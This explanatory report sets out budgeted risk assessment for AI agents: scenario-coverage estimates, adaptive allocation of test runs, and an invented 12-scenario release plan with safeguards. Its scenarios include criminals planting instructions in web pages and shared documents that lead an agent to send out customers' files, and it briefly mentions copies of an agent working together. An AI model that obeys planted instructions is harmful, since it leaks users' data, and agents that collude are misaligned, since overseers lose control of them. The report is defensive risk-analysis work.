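The drafts that people have already written can supply part of the missing number. Suppose eight people at the company with the AI agent, working alone, each write five one-page scenarios, and a colleague sorts the 40 drafts into types. If 12 types appear only once, the chance that the next draft will be of a new type is about 30%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

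P(new) ≈ n₁ / N

Here n₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once and N is the number of drafts. We can see why the formula works by taking one draft out of the pile and looking for its type among the other 39. The search fails only if that type appeared once. Repeating this for every draft gives 12 failures in 40 tries.

The estimate is rough because there are so few drafts. If five other types appeared exactly twice, a 95% range for the true chance would be about 9% to 51%.

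The company can combine this estimate with the stopping rule. Suppose a draft takes half a day and costs $1,200, and five specialists can estimate a new scenario in half a day for $6,000. The company guesses that one new scenario in 50 would change its decision and save it $1 million, so a new scenario is worth $20,000 on average. If the next draft has a 30% chance of producing a new scenario, it is worth $6,000 on average and costs $3,000 on average ($1,200 plus 30% of $6,000). The company should keep drafting until that chance falls below about 9%.

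This assumes that somebody discards the repeats before the specialists see them. If the specialists estimated every draft, the next one would cost $7,200, and the company should already have stopped. The guess that one new scenario in 50 would change the decision matters even more. If only one in 200 would, each would be worth $5,000, less than the cost of estimating it.

The result also depends on how the colleague sorts the drafts. For example, more drafts look new if phishing by email and phishing by text message count as separate types. The company should set the sorting rule before anyone reads the drafts. It could put two scenarios in the same type if the same safeguard would stop both.

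The Good–Turing estimate measures how likely the same writers are to come up with a new type of scenario, not how much of what could go wrong they have covered. If all eight writers specialise in ransomware, they will soon run out of new ideas about it, and the estimate might fall to 5% before any of them thinks of an agent that orders the wrong drugs. A language model can cheaply write hundreds of drafts, but a low estimate would then mean only that this model now produces few new types. The company can check for gaps by asking people from a different background to write some drafts. If six out of 20 drafts by nurses are of types that the model never produced, the model has missed about 30% of what nurses write about.

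The company has to compare the list with real incidents to learn how well it covers them. It can date the list, leave it unchanged and check whether it covers each new incident. Even if it covers the first ten, up to 26% of future incidents could be of types that aren't on the list, by the same calculation as for clean test runs.

### Two to five scenarios, or twenty

Guides to corporate planning commonly recommend two to five scenarios. That number suits a strategy discussion because a group of managers can keep roughly that many futures in mind and debate them in a day. It is little help in deciding how many scenarios an analyst needs to find the dangers in an AI system or estimate its risk.

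*Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, by Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports a simulation in which the number of scenarios does affect a calculation. A planner distributes 20 military assets, such as aircraft and fuel depots, among five bases in the Indo-Pacific. Each base has room for five, so the planner can leave one empty. The simplest plan fills the four most valuable bases. The alternative is to draw 5, 20 or 100 random scenarios, each assigning a threat level to every base. The planner then fills the bases that keep the most value on average. Norris and colleagues score each plan on a combination of readiness, the number of bases in use and cost. The table gives the improvement over the simplest plan.

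| Where the threat falls | 5 scenarios | 20 scenarios | 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on all bases | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly on the most valuable bases | 19.8% | 15.3% | 9.9% |
| Usually on one base at random | 10.2% | 2.8% | 2.9% |

Norris and colleagues conclude that 5 to 20 well-chosen scenarios are enough to get most of the gain. Their own figures don't support this, because the gain shrinks as they add scenarios, even though a planner with more information should do at least as well as one with less.

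This is probably because each plan was scored on the same scenarios used to make it. Suppose all five bases are equally dangerous in the long run, but the threat to each varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The worst-looking base will seem about 10 points more dangerous than it is after five scenarios, and about 2 points more after 100. Avoiding that base achieves nothing, but a planner who checks the plan against the same scenarios will see an improvement, which will look larger with fewer scenarios. The figures for 100 scenarios are therefore probably closest to the real benefit.

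An analyst can avoid this mistake by choosing an option with one set of scenarios and scoring it on a fresh set. If doubling the number of scenarios in the first set no longer improves the score on the fresh set, the first set is large enough. Five scenarios may be plenty when one option is far better than the rest, but 100 may be too few when the difference between options depends on a rare disaster.

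The two recommendations also concern different kinds of scenario. A manager's scenario is a story that takes days to write, while each scenario in the simulation is a list of five random numbers that a computer produces almost instantly. The hospital group could run thousands of random scenarios in a simulation even if it has money for detailed studies of only three attacks.

### Dividing a fixed number of test runs

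When a scenario is a task for an AI agent, testers can run it repeatedly and count the failures. Most benchmarks give every task the same number of runs, so testers run a flight lookup as often as an irreversible flight cancellation. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried moving runs towards the tasks where failures are likely and serious.

The researchers used 70 tasks from an airline's customer service, such as booking a flight or changing a passenger's baggage. The agent was GPT-4o, and a second copy played the customer. Before looking at any results, they gave each task an impact score: 1 for looking something up, 3 for changing a record, 4 if the change also needed a payment or a confirmation, and 5 for an irreversible action. They had 824 recorded runs, between 6 and 17 for each task, and replayed them to see what a tester with a smaller budget would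 have found under different rules.

The main rule is a form of Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between options while still learning about them. In its basic form it works like this:

1. For each task, the computer keeps a distribution of plausible failure rates. Before the first run, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely.
2. It draws one rate at random from each distribution and multiplies it by the task's impact score.
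3. It runs the task with the highest product, updates that task's distribution with the result, and starts again.

After f failures in n runs, the computer draws the failure rate from a Beta(1 + f, 1 + n − f) distribution, whose average is (1 + f)/(2 + n). Here is how four tasks for the hospital group's purchasing agent might stand after 12 runs.

| Task | Impact score | Failures so far | Average failure rate | Average product |
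|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a new supplier | 5 | Not yet run | 50% | 2.5 |
| Change an order | 3 | 3 of 4 | 67% | 2.0 |
| Cancel a contract | 5 | 1 of 4 | 33% | 1.7 |
| Look up the stock of gloves | 1 | 0 of 4 | 17% | 0.2 |

The next run will most likely test paying a new supplier, because a failure there would be serious and nobody knows how often one happens. If the agent then does this task correctly three times, the task's average product falls to 1.0 and most runs will go to other tasks. The computer will still choose it occasionally because the rates are drawn at random.

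Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's full version also predicts the failure rate of untried tasks from their features. For example, if tasks that involve payments have been failing, it starts with a higher estimate for an untried payment task.

To compare the rules, they added up the impact scores of all the failed runs and divided by the highest total possible with hindsight. With 50 runs, that maximum was 250, or 50 failures with an impact of 5 each. Thompson sampling scored 215 on average, and equal division scored 62.

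| Rule | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest impact times failure rate so far | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with task features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

A tester can get most of the benefit with a spreadsheet. Multiplying each task's impact by its failure rate so far, and picking a task at random one time in ten, gives 82% with 50 runs. The task features help only for about the first 100 runs, when most tasks have few results of their own. Thompson sampling is clearly better than the spreadsheet rule at 300 runs, partly because the spreadsheet rule still picks a tenth of its tasks at random, however much the tester has learned.

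Dividing test runs equally among the 70 tasks does badly because 24 of them never failed in any recorded run. With 50 runs, equal division uses about 34% of the runs on those 24 tasks, compared with 3% for Thompson sampling.

The advantage shrinks with a larger budget because Maji and Ghose Chowdhury could use each recorded run only once, so the recordings run out. By 700 runs, a tester using Thompson sampling has found nearly all the recorded failures and has to spend 23% of the runs on tasks that never fail. A tester who divides the runs equally has by then used 85% of the recordings, and so has also found most of the failures.

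Unlike recordings, which run out, live testing lets a tester repeat a failing task indefinitely, and the score counts the same failure each time. If one irreversible task always failed, a tester could get the maximum score by running it 50 times but would learn about only one problem. In the 50-run trial, the failures that Thompson sampling found had an average impact of about 4.9, so nearly all of them came from irreversible actions. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. A company that wants a list of things to repair could stop testing each task after its second failure and spend the remaining runs on the others.

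The result may also not apply to newer agents. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, failed in more than 40% of the recorded runs, so the computer quickly had failures to learn from. If a newer agent fails in 1% of runs, there is a 61% chance that 50 runs will contain no failures. The tester would then be choosing tasks mainly by their impact scores, which takes no special method. Records of an older agent's failures could help the tester start, but only if the new agent tends to fail at the same tasks. All of this evidence comes from one airline benchmark.

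The simulated customer in this trial cost less than 10 cents for 50 runs, not counting the cost of the agent. Near that price, a company should run every task many times. Dividing runs adaptively becomes worthwhile when each run is expensive, for instance because a specialist must spend an hour checking what the agent did. At $300 an hour, checking 824 runs would cost about $247,000, and checking 50 would cost $15,000.

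### Why a search gives the wrong failure rate

A tester who looks for failures will find more of them than a user would. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's cost figures imply that about 44 of the 50 runs failed under Thompson sampling and about 22 under equal division. The agent was the same in both cases, but treating the first result as its failure rate would give 88% instead of 44%.

The failure rates recorded for individual tasks can instead be too low. Suppose a tester runs each task once and gives it nine more runs only if the first one fails. A task with a true failure rate of 50% will pass its first run half the time, and the tester will record a rate of zero. The other half of the time, it will fail an average of 5.5 of its 10 runs, a rate of 55%. The recorded rate therefore averages 27.5% instead of 50%.

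A task that gets few runs may also be more dangerous than it looks. After three runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against mistaking an unexamined task like this for a safe one.

The simplest remedy is to divide the budget in two. The company could pick tasks at random for 20 of its 50 runs, in proportion to how often customers will ask for each one, and use the other 30 runs to search for failures. It should calculate the failure rate from the 20 random runs alone. That rate will be imprecise, since two failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. A company that mainly needs a failure rate should therefore put most of its runs into the random sample.

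When estimating an average over many tasks, running many tasks a few times is usually better than running a few tasks many times. In an extreme case where half of all tasks always fail and the rest never do, running 50 different tasks once each gives a typical error of 7 percentage points, while running 10 tasks five times each gives 16.

Showing that one particular task is safe requires concentrating the runs on that task. Suppose the hospital group wants to let its purchasing agent cancel contracts. If it uses all 50 runs to test cancellations and sees no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. If the group can't accept that many wrongly cancelled contracts, it needs a larger budget, or it can require a staff member to approve each cancellation.

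## A full plan under three budgets

The hospital group can use its purchasing agent without the larger test it cannot afford if a staff member approves every contract cancellation. Planning a whole release involves many such choices. For each scenario, the analyst pays for a study, pays for a safeguard, or shows that neither is needed, and can usually decide which to do by answering four questions about the scenario.

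### The four questions

The analyst asks the questions in column order because the first is the cheapest to answer and a yes makes the others unnecessary.

| Can a bound settle it? | Does the hazard react to the defences? | Can anyone estimate the steps? | Can anyone list the moves? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Either | Worst-case analysis alone |
| No | No | Yes | Not needed | Monte Carlo simulation |
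| No | No | No | Not needed | A safeguard that makes the bound tolerable, or robust decision-making if the causal structure is clear |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Table of attacker choices, then a defender-attacker game or adversarial risk analysis if the best option is still in doubt |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Table of attacker choices, filled in with worst cases |
| No | Yes | Either | No | War game, then a table of the moves that the players found |

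A reaction counts only if it could change which option is best, as it did when criminals could choose between email and the phone. An analyst who isn't sure should answer yes, because checking for a reaction does less harm than missing one.

The last question, whether the list of moves is complete, is the easiest to get wrong, because a specialist who has listed eight moves may well think nothing is missing. The analyst can check by asking a second specialist to write a list without seeing the first. If half the moves on the second list are new, the first list is incomplete.

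### An invented release with 12 scenarios

The example in this section, including its figures, is invented. A company wants to release an AI agent that browses the internet, manages files and makes payments for its customers. It expects to earn $18 million a year from the agent. It counts other people's losses as its own, so it will release the agent only if the expected loss is below $18 million a year.

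The company writes this limit down before the analysis starts. AI developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must do something similar. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these developers choose their own limits but must define them in advance, so they can't relax them just before a release.

A bound takes one expert-day per scenario, and a simulation takes 12. A table of attacker choices takes four expert-days and a war game takes 20, but either can cover two related scenarios. At $300 an hour, an expert-day costs $2,400. Each simulation uses three specialists for two days each and a modeller for six, which is much less work than SaferAI's simulations involve, so it should have few inputs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might rise and fall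 together from 10 to 45.

The company decides to clear any scenario whose worst-case bound is $3 million a year or less, provided that all the cleared scenarios together could not cost more than $10 million.

| Scenario | Worst case in a year ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent buys things the customer didn't want | 3 | Cleared by a spending cap |
| Agent runs up bills for rented computers | 3 | Cleared by a spending cap |
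| Agent books the wrong travel | 1 | Cleared by a spending cap |
| Agent cancels subscriptions the customer wanted | 0.5 | Cleared by a daily limit |
| Agent floods small websites with requests | 0.5 | Cleared by a limit on requests |
| Agent posts spam in customers' names | 0.5 | Cleared by a limit on posts |
| Agent downloads so much that customers pay extra | 0.5 | Cleared by a limit on downloads |
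| Agent deletes customers' files | 60 | Not cleared; does not react |
| Agent pays the wrong account | 40 | Not cleared; does not react |
| Agent breaks customers' websites while editing them | 30 | Not cleared; does not react |
| Criminals use the agent to break into small firms | 200 | Not cleared; attackers react |
| Criminals hide instructions in web pages, and the agent obeys them and sends out customers' files | 150 | Not cleared; attackers react |

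The seven cleared scenarios could cost $9 million together, so they pass. The company's own servers enforce all seven limits.

### What 60 days will buy

The 12 bounds leave 48 days for five scenarios. Simulating all three accidents would take 36 of those days and leave too few for a war game, so the company must choose which accidents to study and which to prevent with a safeguard.

Each of the three accidents has a safeguard that would make it tolerable, and without further study the company would buy all three safeguards. The value of simulating an accident is the probability that the simulation shows its safeguard to be unnecessary, multiplied by the net saving from not buying it.

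| Accident | Safeguard | Net saving if it is unnecessary | Chance of that | Value of a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files | Keep a copy of everything deleted | $3 million | 50% | $1.5 million |
| Payments to the wrong account | Hold each payment for a day | $1 million | 40% | $400,000 |
| Broken websites | Ask the customer to approve each change | $50,000 | 40% | $20,000 |

A simulation costs $28,800, so the first two are worth buying and the third isn't. The company asks customers to approve changes to their websites, which cuts the worst case from $30 million to $1 million.

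The plan spends 20 days on a single war game for both kinds of attack. The same people can play the criminals in both, and they can switch between attacks as real criminals might, such as by giving up on break-ins and planting instructions instead. But each attack gets only half the playing time.

Two simulations bring the total to 56 days. The company should keep the last four days until the game is over. The game shows which moves players make but not the losses that follow, so the company can use those days to make a table comparing each move with each possible defence. In this case, the players who planted instructions found web pages well guarded and used shared documents instead. The table shows that a filter on web pages would do little against them, while a check on everything the agent sends out would work for both routes.

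A plan that replaced the game with the table and simulated all three accidents would take less time, at 52 days. It would be better if a specialist could list the criminals' moves. But here nobody had thought of shared documents, and the third simulation would take more time than it is worth.

### With 30 days or 120

With 30 days, the company has time for the 12 bounds, the table and one simulation, which take 28 days in total. It should simulate the deleted files, where a simulation is most useful, and buy the other two safeguards without further study.

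The table is a weaker substitute for the game, because the specialist who fills it in can only imagine the other side's moves. The company should choose a defence that holds up against every response on the list. It could also sell only to vetted customers at first, which would slow criminals who want to use the agent themselves but not those who plant instructions for other people's agents. A second analyst can use the two remaining days to check that the seven limits are enforced, since nobody will look at those scenarios again.

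| | 30 days | 60 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| War games | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Tables of attacker choices | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulations | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Left over | 2 | 0 | 36 |
| Accidents prevented without a simulation | Payments, websites | Websites | Websites |

The smaller budget mainly makes the company pay for precautions it may not need. Skipping the second simulation saves $28,800 in experts' time but costs the company $400,000 on average. An analyst given 30 days can show this comparison to whoever set the budget, although the figures would change if the extra work delayed the release.

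With 120 days, a second war game is the best addition to the plan. The third simulation still costs more than it is worth. The company guesses that a second game has a 10% chance of changing its choice of defences, that a third has a 4% chance, and that a change would save $1 million on average. The second game is then worth $100,000 and the third $40,000. Each costs $57,600 with its table, so the company should stop after two games, by the same reasoning as the stopping rule for new scenarios.

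The second game should have different players, perhaps including the company's own agent, and should start without a list of scenarios. All 12 scenarios assume either a simple mistake or a human criminal, so the list leaves out agents that work together, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

This brings the total to 84 days and leaves 36. The company should keep 28 in reserve, enough to repeat the whole 30-day plan when a new model or an incident makes the results out of date. It can give back the other eight. Keeping a reserve will be hard in an organisation that takes back unspent money at the end of the year, and analysts there will probably spend it on the third simulation anyway.

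### One wrong answer, followed through the plan

Suppose the analyst with 60 days decides that criminals who plant instructions do not react to defences. The records seem to support this, because 80% of attempts used web pages every year.

The scenario is now simulated instead of being played out in the war game. Simulating it takes 12 days and replaces the simulation of payments, so the company holds every payment for a day without knowing whether it needs to. The people playing criminals in the war game are told to concentrate on break-ins, and nobody discovers the route through shared documents.

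Without a defence, planted instructions would cost $10 million a year on average, $8 million of it through web pages and $2 million through shared documents. With a filter that stops 90% of the attacks through web pages, the simulated loss falls to $2.8 million. Checking everything the agent sends out would leave a loss of $4 million, so the company buys the filter.

If a share f of the criminals who used web pages move to documents and do equally well there, the loss with the filter is:

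0.8 × (1 − f) + 8 × f + 2 = 2.8 + 7.2f

The filter is the better choice only if fewer than one in six of them move. If half do, the loss is $6.4 million, more than twice the simulation's estimate. More draws would not correct the estimate, because f is zero in every draw.

Monitoring may not reveal the mistake either. If the company counts only the attacks its filter catches, the number will fall as criminals move to documents, and the filter will look like a success. The company needs to count thefts by every route.

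The opposite mistake does less harm. If the analyst had treated the deleted files as the work of an opponent, the company would have wasted a few days on a table in which every response was "no change". Fortunately, the bounds came first, and they hold whether or not a scenario involves an opponent.

### Adding up different kinds of result

After 60 days the company has worst cases, simulated averages and a table of responses to attack. The table below gives the results with the chosen safeguards in place.

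| Part of the risk | Loss in a year ($ million) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seven cleared scenarios | 9 | Sum of worst cases |
| Broken websites, with approval | 1 | Worst case |
| Deleted files, without copies | 1 (middle 90% of draws: 0.2 to 2.6) | Simulated average |
| Payments to the wrong account, with a one-day hold | 0.5 (0.1 to 1.4) | Simulated average |
| Both kinds of attack, with the best defence | 8 | Average loss if criminals choose the most damaging move on the list |
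| Total | 19.5 | Cautious figure for the average loss from these 12 scenarios |

The five figures can be added. Average losses add up whether or not the scenarios are linked, and a worst case can stand in for an average because the average can't be higher. Averaging the figures would give 3.9, which isn't an estimate of anything. Adding the tops of the two simulated ranges would give 4.0, which would overstate the top of the combined range unless bad years for files were also bad years for payments.

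The total is above the limit of 18, but nearly half of it comes from the seven scenarios that worry the company least. Nuclear analysts have the same problem. A study of fires at a reactor may assume that some safety systems are lost, to avoid tracing every cable, while the study of equipment failures at the same reactor is more realistic. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US nuclear regulator, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) warn that such caution can hide what drives the risk. They advise showing the decision-maker each part beside the total. If the total breaks the limit only because one part is so cautious, the analyst can study that part more closely.

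The company has no days left for that, but it can halve the two largest spending caps. This cuts the total by $3 million to $16.5 million, which meets the limit. If the analyst had treated the criminals who plant instructions as fixed, the same calculation would have given $15.3 million. With half of them moving to documents, the correct figure would have been $18.9 million, and the company would have released an agent that exceeded the company's limit.

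The results should also include the worst cases of the last five scenarios, because one year of break-ins could cost $200 million even if the average loss is only a few million. If the company could not survive a loss that large, it would need a firm limit on the damage however low the average was, such as a way to shut down every copy of the agent within an hour.

Jackson and colleagues recommend averaging across several models of the same quantity. Weather forecasters weight each model by how well it has predicted in the past. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so the weights would be guesses. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the models rank the same safeguard first, which is easier to do. If a simulation ranks the web filter first but the players in a war game get round it within an hour, the analyst knows to check the simulation's assumption about how well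 the filter works.

### Reporting what nobody examined

The company's total of 16.5 covers only 12 scenarios, not all the risk from the agent. Participants in the workshop thought that many current AI risk models in effect give a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only part of what could happen. That is true when the estimates are realistic, but the company's figure overstates the risk from the listed scenarios and leaves out all the others. The true total could be higher or lower, and the report should include this caveat next to the number.

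According to Drouin and colleagues, an analyst can handle each known gap by extending the model, narrowing the decision so that the gap no longer matters, or using a bound to show that it couldn't change the result. One such gap is the missing scenario in which copies of the agent work together. With 120 days, the company can include it in the second war game. With 60, it could block the copies from exchanging messages, or rely on the one-hour shutdown and calculate how much damage they could do before it took effect. If it does none of these, it should list the scenario as unexamined.

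*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how safety-critical industries handle remaining risks. The developer documents what it did about each one, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on it. The company's risk owner should be someone who can stop the release, because accepting a remaining risk is a business decision that an analyst doesn't have the authority to make alone.

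The evidence behind each figure also matters, and a sentence beside the figure is enough to describe it. The $8 million for attacks depends on one war game and one specialist's table, while the $1 million for websites depends on an approval step that the company can test. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats the strength of the knowledge behind an estimate as information that helps the decision-maker judge whether to gather more data or go ahead. The published version can be shorter, since many in the workshop favoured sharing the general findings widely and keeping the details for trusted technical bodies.

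### How other industries mix guarantees and probabilities

The plan starts with firm limits and uses probabilities only for the risk that remains. The December 2025 review by Touzet and colleagues found both in all five industries it covered, though in very different proportions.

| Industry | Fixed requirements or ratings | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand a set list of severe accidents, even if a safety system fails at the same time | Models of thousands of accident sequences, up to their effects on public health |
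| Aviation | An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of how likely and how severe each hazard is |
| Finance | Banks must withstand severe downturns that regulators specify | Estimates of how much a bank could lose, including its average loss on the worst days |
| Submarines | Builders must prove with checkable evidence that the hull is watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Only for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |
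| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known software flaws | Simulations of losses in money |

The company's plan is closest to the nuclear power industry's approach, on a tiny scale. Submarine engineers would probably reject much of it, since the US Navy's programme does not accept probabilities as evidence for certification because nobody can verify them. A bank would consider 12 days a lot of time to spend on bounds.

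The cybersecurity row fits the pattern least well. A severity score rates how bad a flaw is, but it doesn't guarantee that anything will withstand an attack. Cybersecurity is also the industry most like AI misuse, because attackers adapt to defences. The review shows that these industries use both kinds of method, but it doesn't show that any particular mix made them safer.

AI also has no equivalent of the physical laws that make firm requirements convincing in the other industries. An engineer can use those laws to calculate whether a reactor will stay cool after a pipe breaks. Touzet and colleagues argue that a fixed list of accidents would not work for advanced AI, because its possible behaviour is too varied, models can get round safety rules, and nobody can safely test a catastrophe such as losing control of an AI. They call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved.

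Until then, the most dependable guarantees come from controls outside the model, such as limits on the company's servers. These limits work for money, messages and downloads, which a server can count and cut off. They help much less when an agent gives a criminal useful advice, so the company has to rely on estimates of that risk.

### When to reopen the analysis

Most workshop participants thought that new evidence should prompt an update, and that a fixed schedule is not enough by itself. A yearly review may come months after a much more capable model appears, or waste days when nothing has changed. For the company, the main events and first steps are as follows.

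| Event | Results in doubt | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A new model runs the agent, or its test scores jump | Simulation inputs and the table of attacks | Rerun the capability tests, then repeat up to the whole 30-day plan (28 days) |
| The agent gains a tool or permission | Every bound that assumed it lacked one | A new bound for each scenario affected (1 day each) |
| An incident or near miss outside the list, at this company or another | How complete the list is | A bound for the new scenario (1 day) and a search for others like it |
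| Criminals use an unlisted route | The choice of defence | A new table (4 days) |
| Someone wants to raise a cap or drop a safeguard | The bound and the total | Recalculate before the change |
| Twelve months pass without any of these | Assumptions that may have expired unnoticed | Check each one against recent evidence |

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) similarly bases reviews on both dates and events. Developers that sign it must review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. Listed reasons include serious incidents and near misses involving similar models, so the attack on Hugging Face could be grounds for a review at companies other than OpenAI. The Code also provides for lighter tests along the way, whose results can lead to a fuller assessment, and it doesn't require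 developers to repeat work that is still valid.

Companies' practice may lag behind such plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 10% for its process for handling new risks found after release. The company had committed to updating its risk categories at least once a year, but had not described how a newly discovered risk would lead to further modelling.

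An event can reopen the analysis only if somebody recognises that it contradicts an assumption. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a list of the assumptions behind each input, with the evidence for them and the analyst's confidence in them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that evidence should be dated and traceable to a version of the system, because retraining or a new tool can invalidate it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends stating in advance the conditions under which a safety argument stops being valid.

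For the web filter, the entry would have read, "Fewer than one in six criminals will move from web pages to another route." Written out, the assumption looks doubtful from the start. The company can also test it by measuring thefts through shared documents. If these begin to rise after the filter goes in, the company can spend four days on a new table without waiting for the annual review.
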